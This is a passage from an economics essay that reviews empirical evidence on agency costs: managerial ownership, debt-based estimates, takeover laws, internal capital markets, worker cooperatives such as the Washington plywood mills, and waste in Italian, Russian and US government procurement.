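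Agency costs were significantly higher in firms run by an outsider than in firms run by an insider. They fell as the manager's stake grew and rose with the number of shareholders who were not managers. Monitoring by banks also seemed to lower them, though to a lesser extent. Jensen and Meckling's theory predicts all of these results.

The accounts of a sole owner are an awkward baseline, however, because he can take his income as salary or as profit, and only the salary counts as an expense. He can also charge his car to the business. *Moving from Agency Costs and Private Benefits of Control to Principal Costs* (2024) similarly points out that in Jensen and Meckling's original diagram, a sole owner's perquisites already reduce the value of the firm. If he buys a $50,000 car that is worth $50,000 to him, he wastes nothing, but the expense makes his firm look less efficient, so comparing other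 firms with it understates their agency costs. The sole owner is also not necessarily the best manager available, and a professional who wastes a little may still run the firm better.

Singh and Davidson extended the comparison to large companies in *Agency costs, ownership structure and corporate governance mechanisms* and found a less consistent pattern. Companies whose managers owned more shares got more sales from their assets, but managerial ownership did not significantly deter excessive discretionary spending. Independent directors did not appear to help either.

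Owners can also conflict with each other. Gogineni, Linn and Yadav (2021), in *Vertical and Horizontal Agency Problems in Private Firms*, used data on more than 42,000 British firms and found higher implied agency costs in private firms whose owners held unequal stakes, where a large owner can benefit at the expense of a small one. These costs were higher still when ownership was also separate from management, and lower when there was a second large shareholder.

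### Owners choose how much to own

All of these comparisons assume that the firms would be alike if they had the same owners, which Demsetz and Lehn (1985) disputed in *The Structure of Corporate Ownership*. They accepted that scattered shareholders have less reason to pay attention, but scattered ownership also has advantages. A steel company, for example, needs more capital than one family can safely put into a single business. But a large owner who watches closely is more valuable where profits swing widely, because outsiders find it hard to tell bad management from bad luck.

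We learn little about the effect of changing a firm's ownership by comparing firms that have each settled on the ownership that suits them. The same problem arises with sharecroppers and landlords who chose their own contracts.

Demsetz and Lehn found that ownership in 511 US corporations varied with firm size, the instability of profits and the type of industry, but they found no significant relationship between ownership concentration and profitability. Demsetz and Villalonga (2001), in *Ownership structure and corporate performance*, treated ownership as something that firms choose and again found no significant relationship. *Understanding the Determinants of Managerial Ownership* compared each firm with itself over time and found no conclusive evidence that changes in managers' stakes affected performance.

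Performance can also determine ownership. In *Why Are Firms with More Managerial Ownership Worth Less?*, Fabisik, Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at more than 50,000 company-years between 1988 and 2015. Companies whose managers held more shares had a lower market value relative to their assets, the opposite of what agency theory seems to predict. They attribute this to managers of successful companies selling more of their shares, because those shares are easier to sell.

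A study would find no relationship even if every firm had agency costs, provided each firm had already done what it could to reduce them. To measure these costs, economists need cases where ownership or control changed for reasons unrelated to the business.

In *Agency costs in small firms*, Bianchi and Luomaranta (2025) used records of every limited liability firm in Finland. They found that productivity rose substantially when the chief executive acquired a majority of the shares or the majority owner took over as chief executive. Either change might happen because the firm's prospects had improved, so they also used cases where the chief executive's spouse had a sudden health problem, which makes the chief executive more likely to leave however the firm is doing. The effect was stronger in medium-sized private firms, and there was some evidence that chief executives worked harder when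 they owned more. This is better evidence than a comparison between different firms, although a spouse's illness could also distract a chief executive before he leaves.

### Working back from a company's debts

Another approach is to take a decision that outsiders can observe and estimate how selfish a manager would have to be to make it. Morellec, Nikolov and Schürhoff (2012) applied this to company borrowing in *Corporate Governance and Capital Structure Dynamics*. Companies can usually deduct interest from their taxable profits, so borrowing saves tax. In standard models, companies weigh this saving against the risk of bankruptcy and the cost of issuing debt. These models predict that companies would borrow much more than they do.

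A manager who diverts some of the company's cash to himself has a reason to avoid debt, because interest payments leave him less cash to divert. Suppose borrowing another $10 million would add $600,000 a year in interest and save $180,000 a year in tax. A manager with 5 percent of the shares would gain $9,000 a year from the tax saving. But the borrowing would also cut the company's free cash by $420,000 a year after tax. If he diverts 4.4 percent of free cash, he would lose about $18,000 a year, so he prefers not to borrow.

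Morellec and colleagues modeled this choice and estimated the amount of diversion that best explained how much each company borrowed over time and how often it adjusted its debts. Small agency costs, averaging 1.5 percent of equity value and 0.45 percent for the median company, were enough to explain the low borrowing. The average is well above the median because a minority of companies accounted for much of the total.

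They later applied a broader version of the model to 12,652 companies in 14 countries in *Agency Conflicts Around the World* (2017). In this version the person in charge is a controlling shareholder, which suits most countries better. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1998) concluded in *Corporate Ownership Around the World* that the main agency problem in large companies worldwide is controlling shareholders who enrich themselves at the expense of small shareholders. In the new model, shareholders can also win concessions from lenders when a company gets into trouble.

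In the average company, the controlling shareholder took 4.4 percent of free cash flow in private benefits, and agency conflicts reduced the company's value by 5.4 percent. About 57 percent of that reduction was a transfer between the parties. The other 43 percent was value lost because the company had financed itself badly, which comes to

0.43 × 5.4% ≈ 2.3% of firm value.

In the United States, where controlling shareholders are less common, bad financing made up 63 percent of the agency cost.

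Even the 2.3 percent is not all lost output. A company that borrows too little misses a tax deduction, and the government collects what its owners lose. Output is lost to things like bankruptcies and lawyers' fees, and borrowing too little should make bankruptcies rarer. So the figure is close to useless as an estimate of how much more companies would produce if their managers had no interests of their own.

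The estimate also depends on the model's explanation of why companies borrow as much as they do. The model leaves out several other influences on borrowing, and if companies avoid debt because they dislike risk, the estimate may wrongly count their caution as managers' self-interest. But it covers only financing, so it would leave out the losses from a manager who borrows the right amount and neglects his work.

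Other models give figures of a similar size. *Measuring Agency Costs over the Business Cycle* estimates that, in the half of companies where managers' private benefits were larger, managers captured 0.8 percent of net income, which lowered the total value of companies by 1.7 percent. The cost was 1.9 percent in booms and 1.4 percent in recessions. Estimates based on what buyers pay for control are higher. Morellec and colleagues cite Dyck and Zingales, who found that control was worth 14 percent on average in 393 sales of controlling stakes. That figure measures what a controlling owner expects to gain from a company, and much of that gain is money that would otherwise go to the remaining shareholders.

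Nikolov and Whited (2014), in *Agency Conflicts and Cash*, inferred agency conflicts from companies' cash holdings instead of their debts. Their model gives managers three reasons to depart from shareholders' wishes: they own few shares, their pay depends on the size of the company, and they enjoy perquisites. Perquisites had a critical effect on how much cash companies held, and pay based on size mattered less. Nikolov and Whited also found that low managerial ownership helped explain the rise in companies' cash holdings over the years. Agency conflicts explained little of why small firms also hold a lot of cash.

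Ward and Ying (2021), in *A Model of Market Discipline*, object to measuring agency costs against a company with no conflicts, because no real company may be able to reach that standard. The objection is fair if the aim is to advise shareholders, who have to work with the managers they can hire, but it matters less for estimating the total loss from conflicting interests. Even so, in their own model, agency conflicts distort the decisions of American companies more than the cost of raising money does.

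### When takeovers became harder

A manager who runs a company badly risks a *hostile takeover*, in which a buyer acquires the company's shares against his wishes and replaces him. In the 1980s many American states passed laws that made this harder, typically by barring a hostile buyer from merging with the company for several years. If the threat of a takeover had been making managers run their companies better, companies should have done worse once the laws weakened it.

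Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested this in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), using data on individual factories. The laws applied to companies incorporated in a state, wherever their factories were, so a factory in Ohio might belong to a company incorporated in Delaware and its neighbor to one incorporated in New York. This let Bertrand and Mullainathan compare factories in the same local economy when only some of their owners had gained protection.

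Wages rose at the protected companies, especially for white-collar staff. The companies closed fewer old factories but also opened fewer new ones, and both productivity and profits fell. Managers who wanted to build empires would have opened more factories. The managers of these companies seem instead to have avoided trouble by keeping their staff happy and putting off difficult decisions. The higher wages are a transfer from shareholders to workers, whereas the fall in productivity is a real loss.

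Competition seems to limit this kind of slack. Giroud and Mueller (2010) found in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* that after the laws passed, performance dropped in industries with little competition but did not change significantly in competitive ones.

The weak point of these studies is their reliance on the laws. Catan and Kahan (2016) argued that the laws gave managers little new protection, because boards could already use a *poison pill*, a scheme that lets the other shareholders buy new shares at a discount if a hostile buyer acquires too many. Karpoff and Wittry (2018) reexamined nine studies that had used the laws and found that the conclusions changed substantially after accounting for court rulings, earlier laws and companies' existing defenses.

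Researchers have also used the same laws to study many outcomes. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) lists studies of their effects on innovation, the quality of company accounts and the efficiency of investment. When researchers test so many outcomes, some would appear to respond by chance. This matters less for an early study like Bertrand and Mullainathan's, but their result is better evidence of what unwatched managers prefer than of how much those preferences cost.

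### Lobbying the boss

The chief executive has agents of his own, such as the heads of divisions. A division head who wants a bigger budget has a strong incentive to make her division look good, and she knows more about it than he does. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts called the resulting losses *influence costs* in work that began in the late 1980s. These costs consist of the time people spend lobbying their superiors and the harm to decisions, either because the lobbying works or because the organization limits its own discretion to discourage it.

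A made-up case shows how the second part can arise. A company has $10 million to invest in one of two divisions. In the better division the money would earn $1.2 million a year and in the other it would earn $1 million, but head office doesn't know which is which. If it invites the divisions to make their case, each spends $80,000 worth of staff time on presentations. Suppose that head office then makes the right choice. The company earns

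$1,200,000 − 2 × $80,000 = $1,040,000.

If the company announces that it will split the money equally whatever anyone says, nobody lobbies and it earns $1.1 million. The equal split is the better policy, even though half the money goes to the wrong place. An observer would see no office politics at this company, but influence still costs it $100,000 a year. If the presentations had cost only $40,000 each, listening would have been better, because the company would have earned $1.12 million.

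This may explain some rules that look foolish from outside, such as promoting people by seniority. That rule ignores talent, but it gives employees little reason to try to win the boss's favor. If the heads of both divisions had wanted the company to do well, they could have told head office which division had the better project, and the company would have earned nearly the full $1.2 million. They would still have needed some time to work out the answer, which is a coordination cost.

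Weak divisions have the most to gain from lobbying, since strong ones can point to their results. To stop them lobbying, head office may therefore give weak divisions more than they deserve.

### Budgets inside large companies

Raghuram Rajan, Henri Servaes and Luigi Zingales looked for this pattern in *The Cost of Diversity* (2000). In their model, a division can invest in a project that is good for the whole company or in a worse one whose returns it can keep for itself. A strong division that expects to share its gains with a weak one will tend to choose the worse project. Head office can make cooperation more attractive by moving money to the weak division, which makes the two less unequal. The model predicts that the more the divisions differ, the more money head office will misallocate to the weak one.

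They tested this on diversified American companies from 1980 to 1993. Money tended to move toward divisions with better opportunities when a company's divisions were more alike in size and prospects. When the divisions were very different, money tended to move toward those with worse opportunities, and the companies were worth less.

Nobody can observe a division's investment opportunities directly, though. Rajan and colleagues inferred them from the stock market value of companies that operated only in that division's industry, but a division of a conglomerate may have very different prospects from an independent company. Toni Whited (2001) showed that errors in this measure could make money look badly allocated. When she corrected for them, the evidence of inefficient investment disappeared.

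Markus Glaser, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Zacharias Sautner avoided some of this difficulty in *Opening the Black Box* (2013) by studying a single multinational conglomerate. They obtained internal records of what each unit was meant to receive and what it actually received, and surveyed the unit heads. When the conglomerate unexpectedly received cash, the more powerful and better-connected heads got more of it and increased investment much more than their colleagues did. Their units then performed worse and became less productive, so the extra money had not gone to the best projects.

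The company is a single case, and it was unusual in opening its books to researchers. Duchin and Sosyura (2013) found that in large American companies generally, division heads with social ties to the chief executive received more capital. These ties went along with worse investment where shareholders had little control, but with better investment where outsiders found it hard to judge the business, presumably because chief executives learned more from people they knew.

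### Whether diversified companies are worth less

If internal politics were very costly, companies with several unrelated businesses should be worth less than those businesses would be separately. Berger and Ofek (1995) estimated what each part of a diversified company would be worth if investors valued it like a specialized company in the same industry, then compared the sum with the company's actual value. Between 1986 and 1991, diversified companies were worth 13 to 15 percent less than the sum of their parts.

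Several economists have since argued that diversification did not cause most of this discount. Campa and Kedia (2002) found that companies that diversified differed from other companies before diversifying, and that the discount shrank or even became a premium after controlling for these differences. Graham, Lemmon and Wolf (2002) found that many of the companies conglomerates buy were already valued below their industry peers, so adding one lowers the conglomerate's value relative to its industries even if the purchase destroys no value. Villalonga (2004) used data on companies' individual business sites instead of the divisions they report in their accounts, and found that diversified companies were worth more than specialized ones.

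Antoinette Schoar (2002) measured productivity instead of share prices. She found that factories belonging to diversified companies were more productive than comparable factories elsewhere. When a company diversified further, the factories it bought improved, but the ones it already had got worse, and the company as a whole lost productivity. Managers seem to have neglected the old businesses for the new ones. Diversified companies also paid higher wages, which could explain why investors valued them less even though they were more productive.

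The 13 to 15 percent therefore probably overstates the cost of internal politics by a wide margin. As a rough calculation, if a company's capital could earn 12 percent a year, but lobbying sends a fifth of it to projects that earn only 10 percent, the average return falls to 11.6 percent and profit falls by 3.3 percent. If profit is a third of what the company produces and the rest goes to labor, output falls by only about 1 percent. The time managers spend lobbying would add to that loss.

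## Worker cooperatives and employee-owned firms

In a *worker cooperative*, the workers own the firm, elect its directors (usually with one vote each) and share its profit. A member who cuts waste gets a share of the savings, which would go to the shareholders at an ordinary company. He also has less reason to hide a quicker way of doing his job, because no separate owner can use it against him. If firms lose a lot to differing interests, cooperatives should produce more than other firms from the same labor, machines and materials.

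### The 1/N problem

If the *N* members of a cooperative share its profit equally, each keeps 1/*N* of the profit his extra effort adds. Out of every extra $100, a member keeps $10 in a ten-person cooperative and 10 cents in a thousand-person one, compared with $50 for a sharecropper on half shares.

Suppose a worker can produce more each day than the minimum his firm can enforce, and that producing *x* dollars' worth of extra output is as burdensome to him as losing *x*²/100 dollars. The burden of the last dollar's worth is then *x*/50 dollars. The efficient amount of extra output is $50, where that burden reaches a dollar. The total burden at that point is $25, which leaves a net gain of $25. But if the firm is a cooperative that divides its income equally among *N* members, each member receives only 1/*N* of every extra dollar he produces. A member who considers only his own pay therefore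 stops when the burden of the last dollar's worth reaches 1/*N* dollars, at *x* = 50/*N*.

| | 10 members | 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output he chooses | $5 | 5 cents |
| Share of the possible net gain | 19% | 0.2% |
| What he gains by not doing the full $50 | $20.25 | $24.95 |
| What each colleague loses as a result | $4.50 | 5 cents |

Each of the ten members of the small firm would be $25 a day better off if they all did the full $50 worth of work, but is only $4.75 better off when each considers only his own share. Economists call this *free riding*, and Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz made it a standard objection to cooperatives in 1972.

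### Colleagues who watch each other

The usual reply is that members monitor each other. People who work side by side can see who is coasting, and in a cooperative that coasting costs them money. The economists Eugene Kandel and Edward Lazear developed this argument in 1992.

In the table, a shirker gains $20 to $25 in both firms, and colleagues have to make shirking unpleasant enough to outweigh that gain. But each colleague has $4.50 a day at stake in the small firm and only 5 cents in the large one, so mutual monitoring has a 1/*N* problem too. It can still work if it takes little effort, as a sharp remark over lunch does. People may also object to shirkers because they find shirking unfair, regardless of how much they lose by it.

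Employees with a stake in their company seem to monitor each other more. *Employee ownership and firm performance* (O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé, 2016) describes a survey by Freeman and colleagues of 41,206 employees at 14 firms, in which employee ownership was associated with more monitoring of fellow workers and more participation in decisions. *Does employee ownership improve performance?*, an IZA World of Labor review of more than 100 studies, concludes that monitoring by colleagues and a sense of reciprocity often overcome free riding.

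### Plywood mills in Washington State

The plywood industry of the American Northwest was the best place to compare cooperatives with ordinary firms, because both made the same product with the same machines for decades. *Participation and Productivity* (Craig and Pencavel, 1995) uses data on 34 mills in Washington State between 1968 and 1986. Seven were cooperatives, 19 were unionized conventional mills and eight were non-union conventional mills.

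The cooperatives needed far fewer supervisors. A survey by Edward Greenberg found that they typically had one or two per shift, while conventional mills had six or seven. When one cooperative became a conventional mill, it quadrupled its number of supervisors. Greenberg also found that members were more willing to step outside their assigned jobs to fix a production problem. The cooperatives reported many more accidents, though, possibly because they had fewer supervisors. Members could claim for injuries more easily with no supervisor around, but another researcher, Leon Grunberg, thought that they also gave safety a very low priority.

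Output per hour was no higher in the cooperatives than in the non-union mills, and may have been lower. The cooperatives' advantage was in their use of wood. They got 43 percent more plywood per log than the non-union mills (a difference of 0.36 in natural logarithms). Workers can raise this yield by cutting the veneer to the right width and wasting less of it. An earlier study by Berman and Berman, which did not count logs as an input, estimated that cooperatives produced about 19 percent less than conventional mills with the same inputs.

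Craig and Pencavel estimated how output depended on labor, logs and machinery in each of the three types of mill. They then calculated what mills with the same inputs would have produced under each relationship. The cooperatives' relationship gave 6 to 14 percent more output than the other two, so conventional mills produced 6 to 12 percent less than they could have as cooperatives. A simpler comparison put the cooperatives 13 to 15 percent ahead of the non-union mills, but its margin of error included zero. Craig and Pencavel concluded that worker ownership brought neither major gains nor major losses in efficiency.

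Ownership was not assigned at random, so the gap could reflect which mills became cooperatives. This is less of a worry because most of the cooperatives dated from the decade after the Second World War, when groups of workers followed the example of Olympia Veneer, a successful early cooperative. Any special advantage a mill had then would probably have disappeared by 1968.

Survival could also distort the comparison if weak cooperatives closed and only good ones remained. Craig and Pencavel found no material difference in failure rates between the two kinds of mill. Some cooperatives also disappeared because they did well. Olympia Veneer bought back departing members' shares instead of admitting new members, until only a few of its workers were owners, and then sold itself to a large corporation in 1954.

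### Cooperatives in France and Italy

That evidence is narrow because it covers only one industry in one state. *Productivity, Capital, and Labor in Labor-Managed and Conventional Firms* (Fakhfakh, Pérotin and Gago, 2012) makes a similar comparison across a range of French industries, including services. The sample had 500 cooperatives and 7,000 conventional firms, according to *French Employee-Owned Companies Perform Well* (2010), a summary by NCEO, which promotes employee ownership. Fakhfakh and colleagues found that, on average, both groups would produce at least as much if they used their inputs the way cooperatives did.

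The French cooperatives also grew at least as fast as other firms and were no smaller. Even so, many are small enough for colleagues to watch each other easily. *The Performance of Workers Cooperatives* reports that 55 percent of French worker cooperatives have fewer than ten employees, compared with about 80 percent of all French firms with employees.

Benveniste (2026), in *Buying Out the Means of Production*, followed Italian companies as their employees bought them and turned them into cooperatives, usually when the companies were in trouble. The study compared them with similar companies that restructured in the same year but kept conventional owners. Value added per worker rose by 14 percent relative to the comparison group, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

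Employment in these firms fell by about 36 percent in the year after the buyout, then recovered. Benveniste thinks most of those who left did so voluntarily, because joining meant putting their unemployment benefits into the new firm. If those who stayed were more committed or capable, some of the 14 percent would come from that sorting rather than from greater effort.

Members of Italian cooperatives also get less than 1/*N* of the profit, because the law requires cooperatives to put at least 30 percent of it into reserves that members can never withdraw. Each member of a ten-person cooperative can therefore receive at most $7 from an extra $100 of profit.

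### Small stakes in large companies

Far more people own a few shares in an otherwise ordinary company than belong to a cooperative. *Worker Participation and Productivity in Labor-Managed and Participatory Capitalist Firms* (Doucouliagos, 1995) combined 43 studies to compare the two kinds of firm, and reported correlations between productivity and different ways of involving workers.

| Arrangement | Cooperatives | Other firms |
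|---|---|---|
| Profit sharing | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Worker ownership | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Taking part in decisions | 0.10 | 0.04 |

All the correlations are small, but each is larger in cooperatives, where workers usually get more of the profit and have more control. The figure for participation in decisions at other firms leaves out three studies of German laws that required companies to give workers a say, which found a correlation of −0.11. Doucouliagos warned that none of these figures shows cause and effect. A later analysis of 355 estimates, *Is Profit Sharing Productive?*, also found a larger effect in cooperatives after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results.

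O'Boyle and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.04 between employee share plans and company performance across 102 samples. A correlation is not a percentage of output, so it cannot go into the loss multiplier. As a rough illustration of its size, if half of all firms had share plans and productivity had a standard deviation of 40 percent, a correlation of 0.04 would mean that firms with plans produced about 3 percent more. O'Boyle and colleagues also calculated that performance was 35 percent higher at firms with employee ownership, but this figure does not adjust for size or any other difference between the firms, and they advise caution about it.

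The 1/*N* problem implies that share plans should work better in smaller firms. O'Boyle and colleagues found no such pattern, but they could test it on only 19 samples. Kim and Ouimet (2014), in *Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership*, found that plans holding less than 5 percent of a company's shares benefited both employees and shareholders at companies of moderate size, and that the effects were weaker at companies with more employees. At the moderate-sized companies, wages rose by 20 percent and share prices by 21 percent on average, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2013), a trade magazine for accountants.

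Those changes are surprisingly large for such small stakes. If a thousand employees own 5 percent of a company between them, each gains half a cent when its value rises by $100. That is too little to make anyone work harder, so if the plans caused the gains, they must have done so in another way, such as by encouraging colleagues to cooperate. Plans that held more shares had little effect on average. Kim and Ouimet attribute this to companies that adopted them for reasons other than motivating staff. O'Boyle and colleagues note that one such reason is to make a takeover harder.

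The largest recent study, a March 2026 working paper by Kurtulus and colleagues, covers about 44,000 American manufacturing workplaces. Optio's *Employee Ownership Lifts Productivity 5.6 to 6.7%, New Census Study Finds* (2026) reports its main result and presents the gain as an effect of ownership. Optio sells services to companies with share plans, and well-run companies may be more likely to set up such plans, which could account for some of the gain.

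### Who leaves when everyone earns the same

Cooperative members tend to vote for more equal pay. The plywood cooperatives paid almost everyone the same hourly wage, while the best-paid workers in unionized mills earned about 2.5 times as much as the worst-paid. After the Italian buyouts, wages fell by 12.7 percent near the top of the scale and by 3.5 percent near the bottom, although members also received a share of any profit.

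Members of an Israeli *kibbutz* traditionally shared their income equally, whatever work they did. A member therefore earned almost nothing extra by working harder, and those who could earn high salaries elsewhere gave up a lot by staying. The economist Ran Abramitzky, whose work Benveniste cites, found that high earners were more likely to leave.

Departures like these can lead to more departures. Suppose four members could earn $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000 a year, in the community or outside it, and they share the total equally, so each gets $70,000. If the highest earner leaves, the share falls to $60,000, which gives the next-highest earner more reason to go. Commitment to the community can stop these further departures. If each member values communal life at $25,000 a year, the highest earner still leaves, because he would give up $30,000 by staying. The next-highest earner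 then stays, because he would give up only $20,000.

When the productive member in this example leaves the community, the country loses no output, because he produces as much elsewhere. We also can't infer from the departures how hard the remaining members worked. People who stay despite earning less than they could elsewhere are unusually committed, so they probably shirk less than a random group would under the same rules.

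### Why cooperatives are rare

Cooperatives are rare, which is odd if they are at least as productive as other firms. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) that they are rare because owners with different interests find it hard to make decisions together. He expected employee ownership to work best among people in similar positions, such as the partners in a law firm.

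Members of a cooperative can vote down a worthwhile change even when everyone is well informed. Suppose a night shift would add $100,000 a year to the profit of a cooperative with 50 members, or $2,000 each. Thirty of them would have to work it, and each would need $3,000 a year to make up for the burden. The total burden is $90,000, so the night shift is worth having, but those 30 members would each lose $1,000 overall and would vote it down. If all 50 took turns, the burden would be $1,800 each and everyone would vote in favor. The members could also agree to pay the night workers extra, but they would have to spend time negotiating the amount.

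The plywood cooperatives fit Hansmann's explanation well. Most members had similar jobs and equal pay, and some of the electricians and maintenance workers, whose work was very different, were hired employees without a vote. The founders of Olympia Veneer shared a Scandinavian background. Craig and Pencavel describe a Boston taxi cooperative that was started mainly by Jewish immigrants from Eastern Europe and declined partly because later arrivals cared more about quick earnings than long-term investment. Collective control was also hard on managers. One, whose mill had stopped being a cooperative, recalled having had "250 bosses".

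Craig and Pencavel give more weight to financial problems. In the 1980s a share in one of the most profitable mills cost more than $80,000, most or all of many workers' wealth, so a worker could lose both his job and his savings if the mill failed. Banks were wary of lending to a firm with so many people in charge, and often demanded a mortgage on the mill or a limit on members' pay. Craig and Pencavel think these problems roughly canceled out the cooperatives' small advantage in production, which would explain why neither kind of mill drove out the other in 70 years.

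### A share of the profit and a shared goal

Agency costs could be large even though these gains are small. In a mill with 250 members, each gets 40 cents of an extra $100 in profit, while a worker who cared only about the mill's total profit would count the whole $100. By the earlier formula, the profit share alone would secure less than 1 percent of the possible net gain from extra effort.

A cooperative also has costs that people with a shared goal would avoid, because its members still disagree about shifts and investment and still need a few supervisors. Conventional mills, meanwhile, already prevent some shirking through supervision. The 6 to 12 percent from the plywood mills is therefore probably less than their full agency cost.

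The figure could also be too high, because the cooperatives may have attracted better workers, and some of their advantage may have come from members helping each other across job boundaries, which partly reduces coordination costs. The 6 to 12 percent is therefore a plausible but uncertain minimum for agency costs in that industry. The correlation of 0.04 for employee share plans isn't even a minimum, because most of the companies studied still belonged mainly to outside shareholders.

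## Waste in government purchasing

Unlike members of a cooperative, who share whatever the firm saves, an official who buys laptops for a ministry keeps none of the savings, and other people will use most of the laptops. Bandiera, Bosio and Spagnolo (2021), in *Procurement in Focus*, call government purchasing, or *procurement*, a textbook example of moral hazard. Procurement accounts for about 15 percent of GDP in most economies, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *Buyer Competence and Procurement Renegotiations*.

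Suppose a hospital pays €1,000 for a computer that it could have bought for €800. If the purchasing official chose the expensive supplier in return for a €100 bribe, the extra €200 is *active waste*, meaning overspending that benefits the official. If he didn't know that anyone charged less, it is *passive waste*, which benefits no official. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti introduced this distinction in *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (2009) and estimated that 83 percent of the waste in a set of Italian purchases was passive.

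### What Italian public bodies paid

The data came from a survey that Italy's statistical agency sent to 500 public bodies, including ministries, town councils, universities and health centers. The survey covers 6,068 purchases of 21 goods by 208 bodies between 1999 and 2005, with the price, quantity, brand, model and delivery terms. *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization* (Lotti, Muço and colleagues, 2023) later reused the survey.

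The goods were standardized products such as paper, desks and laptops. A ream of paper does the same job in a hospital as in a ministry, so price differences are easier to interpret than they would be for bridges. In the purchases that Lotti and colleagues analyzed, the standard deviation of the price of paper within a year was 38 percent of the average price, compared with 5 percent for lunch vouchers.

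Some of that spread reflects better paper or smaller orders. Bandiera and colleagues therefore compared equivalent goods and still found that some public bodies paid systematically more than others. In an earlier version of the study, Prat, Bandiera and Valletti (2008) reported that central government paid at least 22 percent more than semi-autonomous agencies, with local government in between.

They estimated total waste by comparing every body with the one at the 10th percentile, which paid lower prices than 90 percent of the others. If every body had paid those prices, spending would have fallen by 21 percent, and the original budget would have bought about 1.27 times as many goods (1/0.79). FREE Policy Briefs reports that the savings could reach 1.6 to 2.1 percent of Italian GDP. That estimate applies the 21 percent to purchases worth 8 to 10 percent of GDP, so it assumes that the government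 overpays for everything else about as much as for paper and desks.

The benchmark misses any waste that all the bodies share. If every buyer in Italy had taken a 5 percent bribe, prices would have been higher everywhere and the comparison would not have detected the waste.

The 21 percent is a loss to taxpayers, but much of it may be a gain to suppliers. When the hospital pays €200 too much for a computer, the supplier usually keeps most of the money. If €50 of it covers the supplier's cost of filling in forms and waiting months for payment, only that €50, or 5 percent of the price, is lost output. This is true of both active and passive waste, because the distinction depends only on whether the official benefits.

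### Who bought from the central agency

In 2000 Italy set up Consip, a central purchasing agency. Consip held auctions for large, time-limited agreements, in which the winning supplier promised to sell a product at a fixed price to any public body that asked. While an agreement was in force, a hospital could order from Consip's supplier or keep buying on its own.

Suppose the supplier charges €850 for the hospital's computer. An honest buyer who has been paying €1,000 can switch and save the hospital €150 at no loss to himself, but a corrupt buyer who switches loses his €100 bribe, because a supplier with a signed fixed-price agreement has little reason to pay him. According to the summary in Ferraresi (2021), bodies were more likely to buy from Consip the more they had been paying before. If bribes explained most of the high prices, the bodies that paid the most should have avoided Consip.

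The same reasoning can give a rough estimate of how much waste is passive. If ten hospitals each overpay by €200 for a computer and eight of them switch, at most two can be overpaying because of bribes, so at least 80 percent of the waste is passive. The remaining two may also be honest, since some buyers prefer a local supplier who delivers quickly. Bandiera and colleagues used a formal model of buyers' choices instead of a simple count, and estimated that 83 percent of the waste is passive. Total waste is 21 percent of spending, so about 17 percentage points are passive and 4 are active.

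The argument assumes that corrupt officials avoid Consip, but an official who takes bribes on building contracts might still buy paper from Consip to look honest.

It also assumes that officials were free to choose. Central government bodies had to use Consip from 2000 to 2002, and for a short time in 2003 every public body did, although they could opt out by declaring that Consip's products did not meet their needs. According to Lotti and colleagues, ministries used Consip for about 55 percent of the purchases they made while an agreement was in force, and universities for about 21 percent. Central government also paid the highest prices. Passive waste would produce this pattern, but the legal obligation could also account for some of it.

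Some of the estimated waste may also reflect differences in quality. Bandiera and colleagues estimated that buying through Consip saved 28 percent. Lotti and colleagues raised this to 37 percent, because Consip had also pushed down the prices used for comparison, and then cut it to 20 percent after accounting for brands. If brands explain a similar share of the price differences between public bodies, total waste is well below 21 percent. But a ministry that pays extra for a famous brand when a cheaper one would do is arguably still wasting money.

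### Learning the right price

Lotti and colleagues focused on public bodies that kept buying for themselves. After Consip entered a market, these bodies paid 22 percent less on average for similar goods.

Lotti and colleagues concluded that buyers had mainly learned from Consip's published prices what they ought to be paying. If buyers had instead bargained harder because they could threaten to buy from Consip, prices should have gone back up whenever an agreement expired, and they did not seem to. Most of the savings came from less competent buyers and from complicated goods such as laptops and projectors, whose proper price is harder to guess than that of a desk. Bucciol, Camboni and Valbonesi found a similar pattern when Italy introduced reference prices for medical devices. According to Lotti and colleagues, only the less competent buyers paid less afterward.

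This looks like a coordination cost, because one part of the government knew the right price and another did not. But a published price also makes an inflated invoice look suspicious, so part of the 22 percent may have come from corrupt officials becoming more careful.

### Competent and incompetent buyers

Michael Best, Jonas Hjort and David Szakonyi (2017) used 16 million Russian government purchases to study how much the outcome of a purchase depends on who does the buying. Because many officials bought for several organizations, and many organizations used several officials, the researchers could separate the official's influence from the organization's.

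Individual officials and organizations together accounted for over 40 percent of the variation in prices, after adjusting for quality. That share could be the same whether prices differed by a few rubles or by thousands, so it doesn't measure how much money was wasted. The estimated savings are more useful for that. The government would save about $13 billion a year if the least effective quarter of officials and organizations became as effective as those at the 75th percentile, which FREE Policy Briefs notes is about a fifth of what all levels of Russian government spent on health care. This estimate doesn't show how much of the waste is active, because an official who always pays too much may be either corrupt or bad at the job.

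Services and construction are harder to study because no two projects are alike. Francesco Decarolis and colleagues examined delays, cost overruns and renegotiations in US federal contracts. They excluded delays and overruns caused by government requests for extra work but counted every renegotiation, because haggling is costly whatever the reason. They measured a bureau's competence by how its employees rated the quality of their unit's work.

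Comparing bureaus' ratings with their delays and overruns is misleading because competent bureaus tend to get the difficult projects. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the highest ratings but did worse on delays and overruns than the Departments of Justice and Veterans Affairs, which had the lowest. To estimate the effect of competence, Decarolis and colleagues therefore used the deaths of managers and of young, well-paid office staff, which can reduce a bureau's competence for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of its contracts.

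When a bureau's competence rose by one standard deviation, days of delay on its contracts fell by 23 percent, cost overruns by 29 percent and renegotiations by about half. If every bureau had been as competent as NASA, overruns would have been $6.7 billion lower over the whole study period. These estimates were roughly ten times as large as the simple correlation, so it matters a lot whether an official's death affects contracts only by lowering the bureau's general competence. A contract may also run late just because the person in charge of it has died.

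Decarolis and colleagues also tried to find out whether cooperation among employees, skills, or incentives contributed most to a bureau's competence. Cooperation seemed to matter most, though they call this evidence suggestive. If they are right, much of the loss comes from poor coordination, and motivating officials better would not be enough to remove it.

### When checks raise prices

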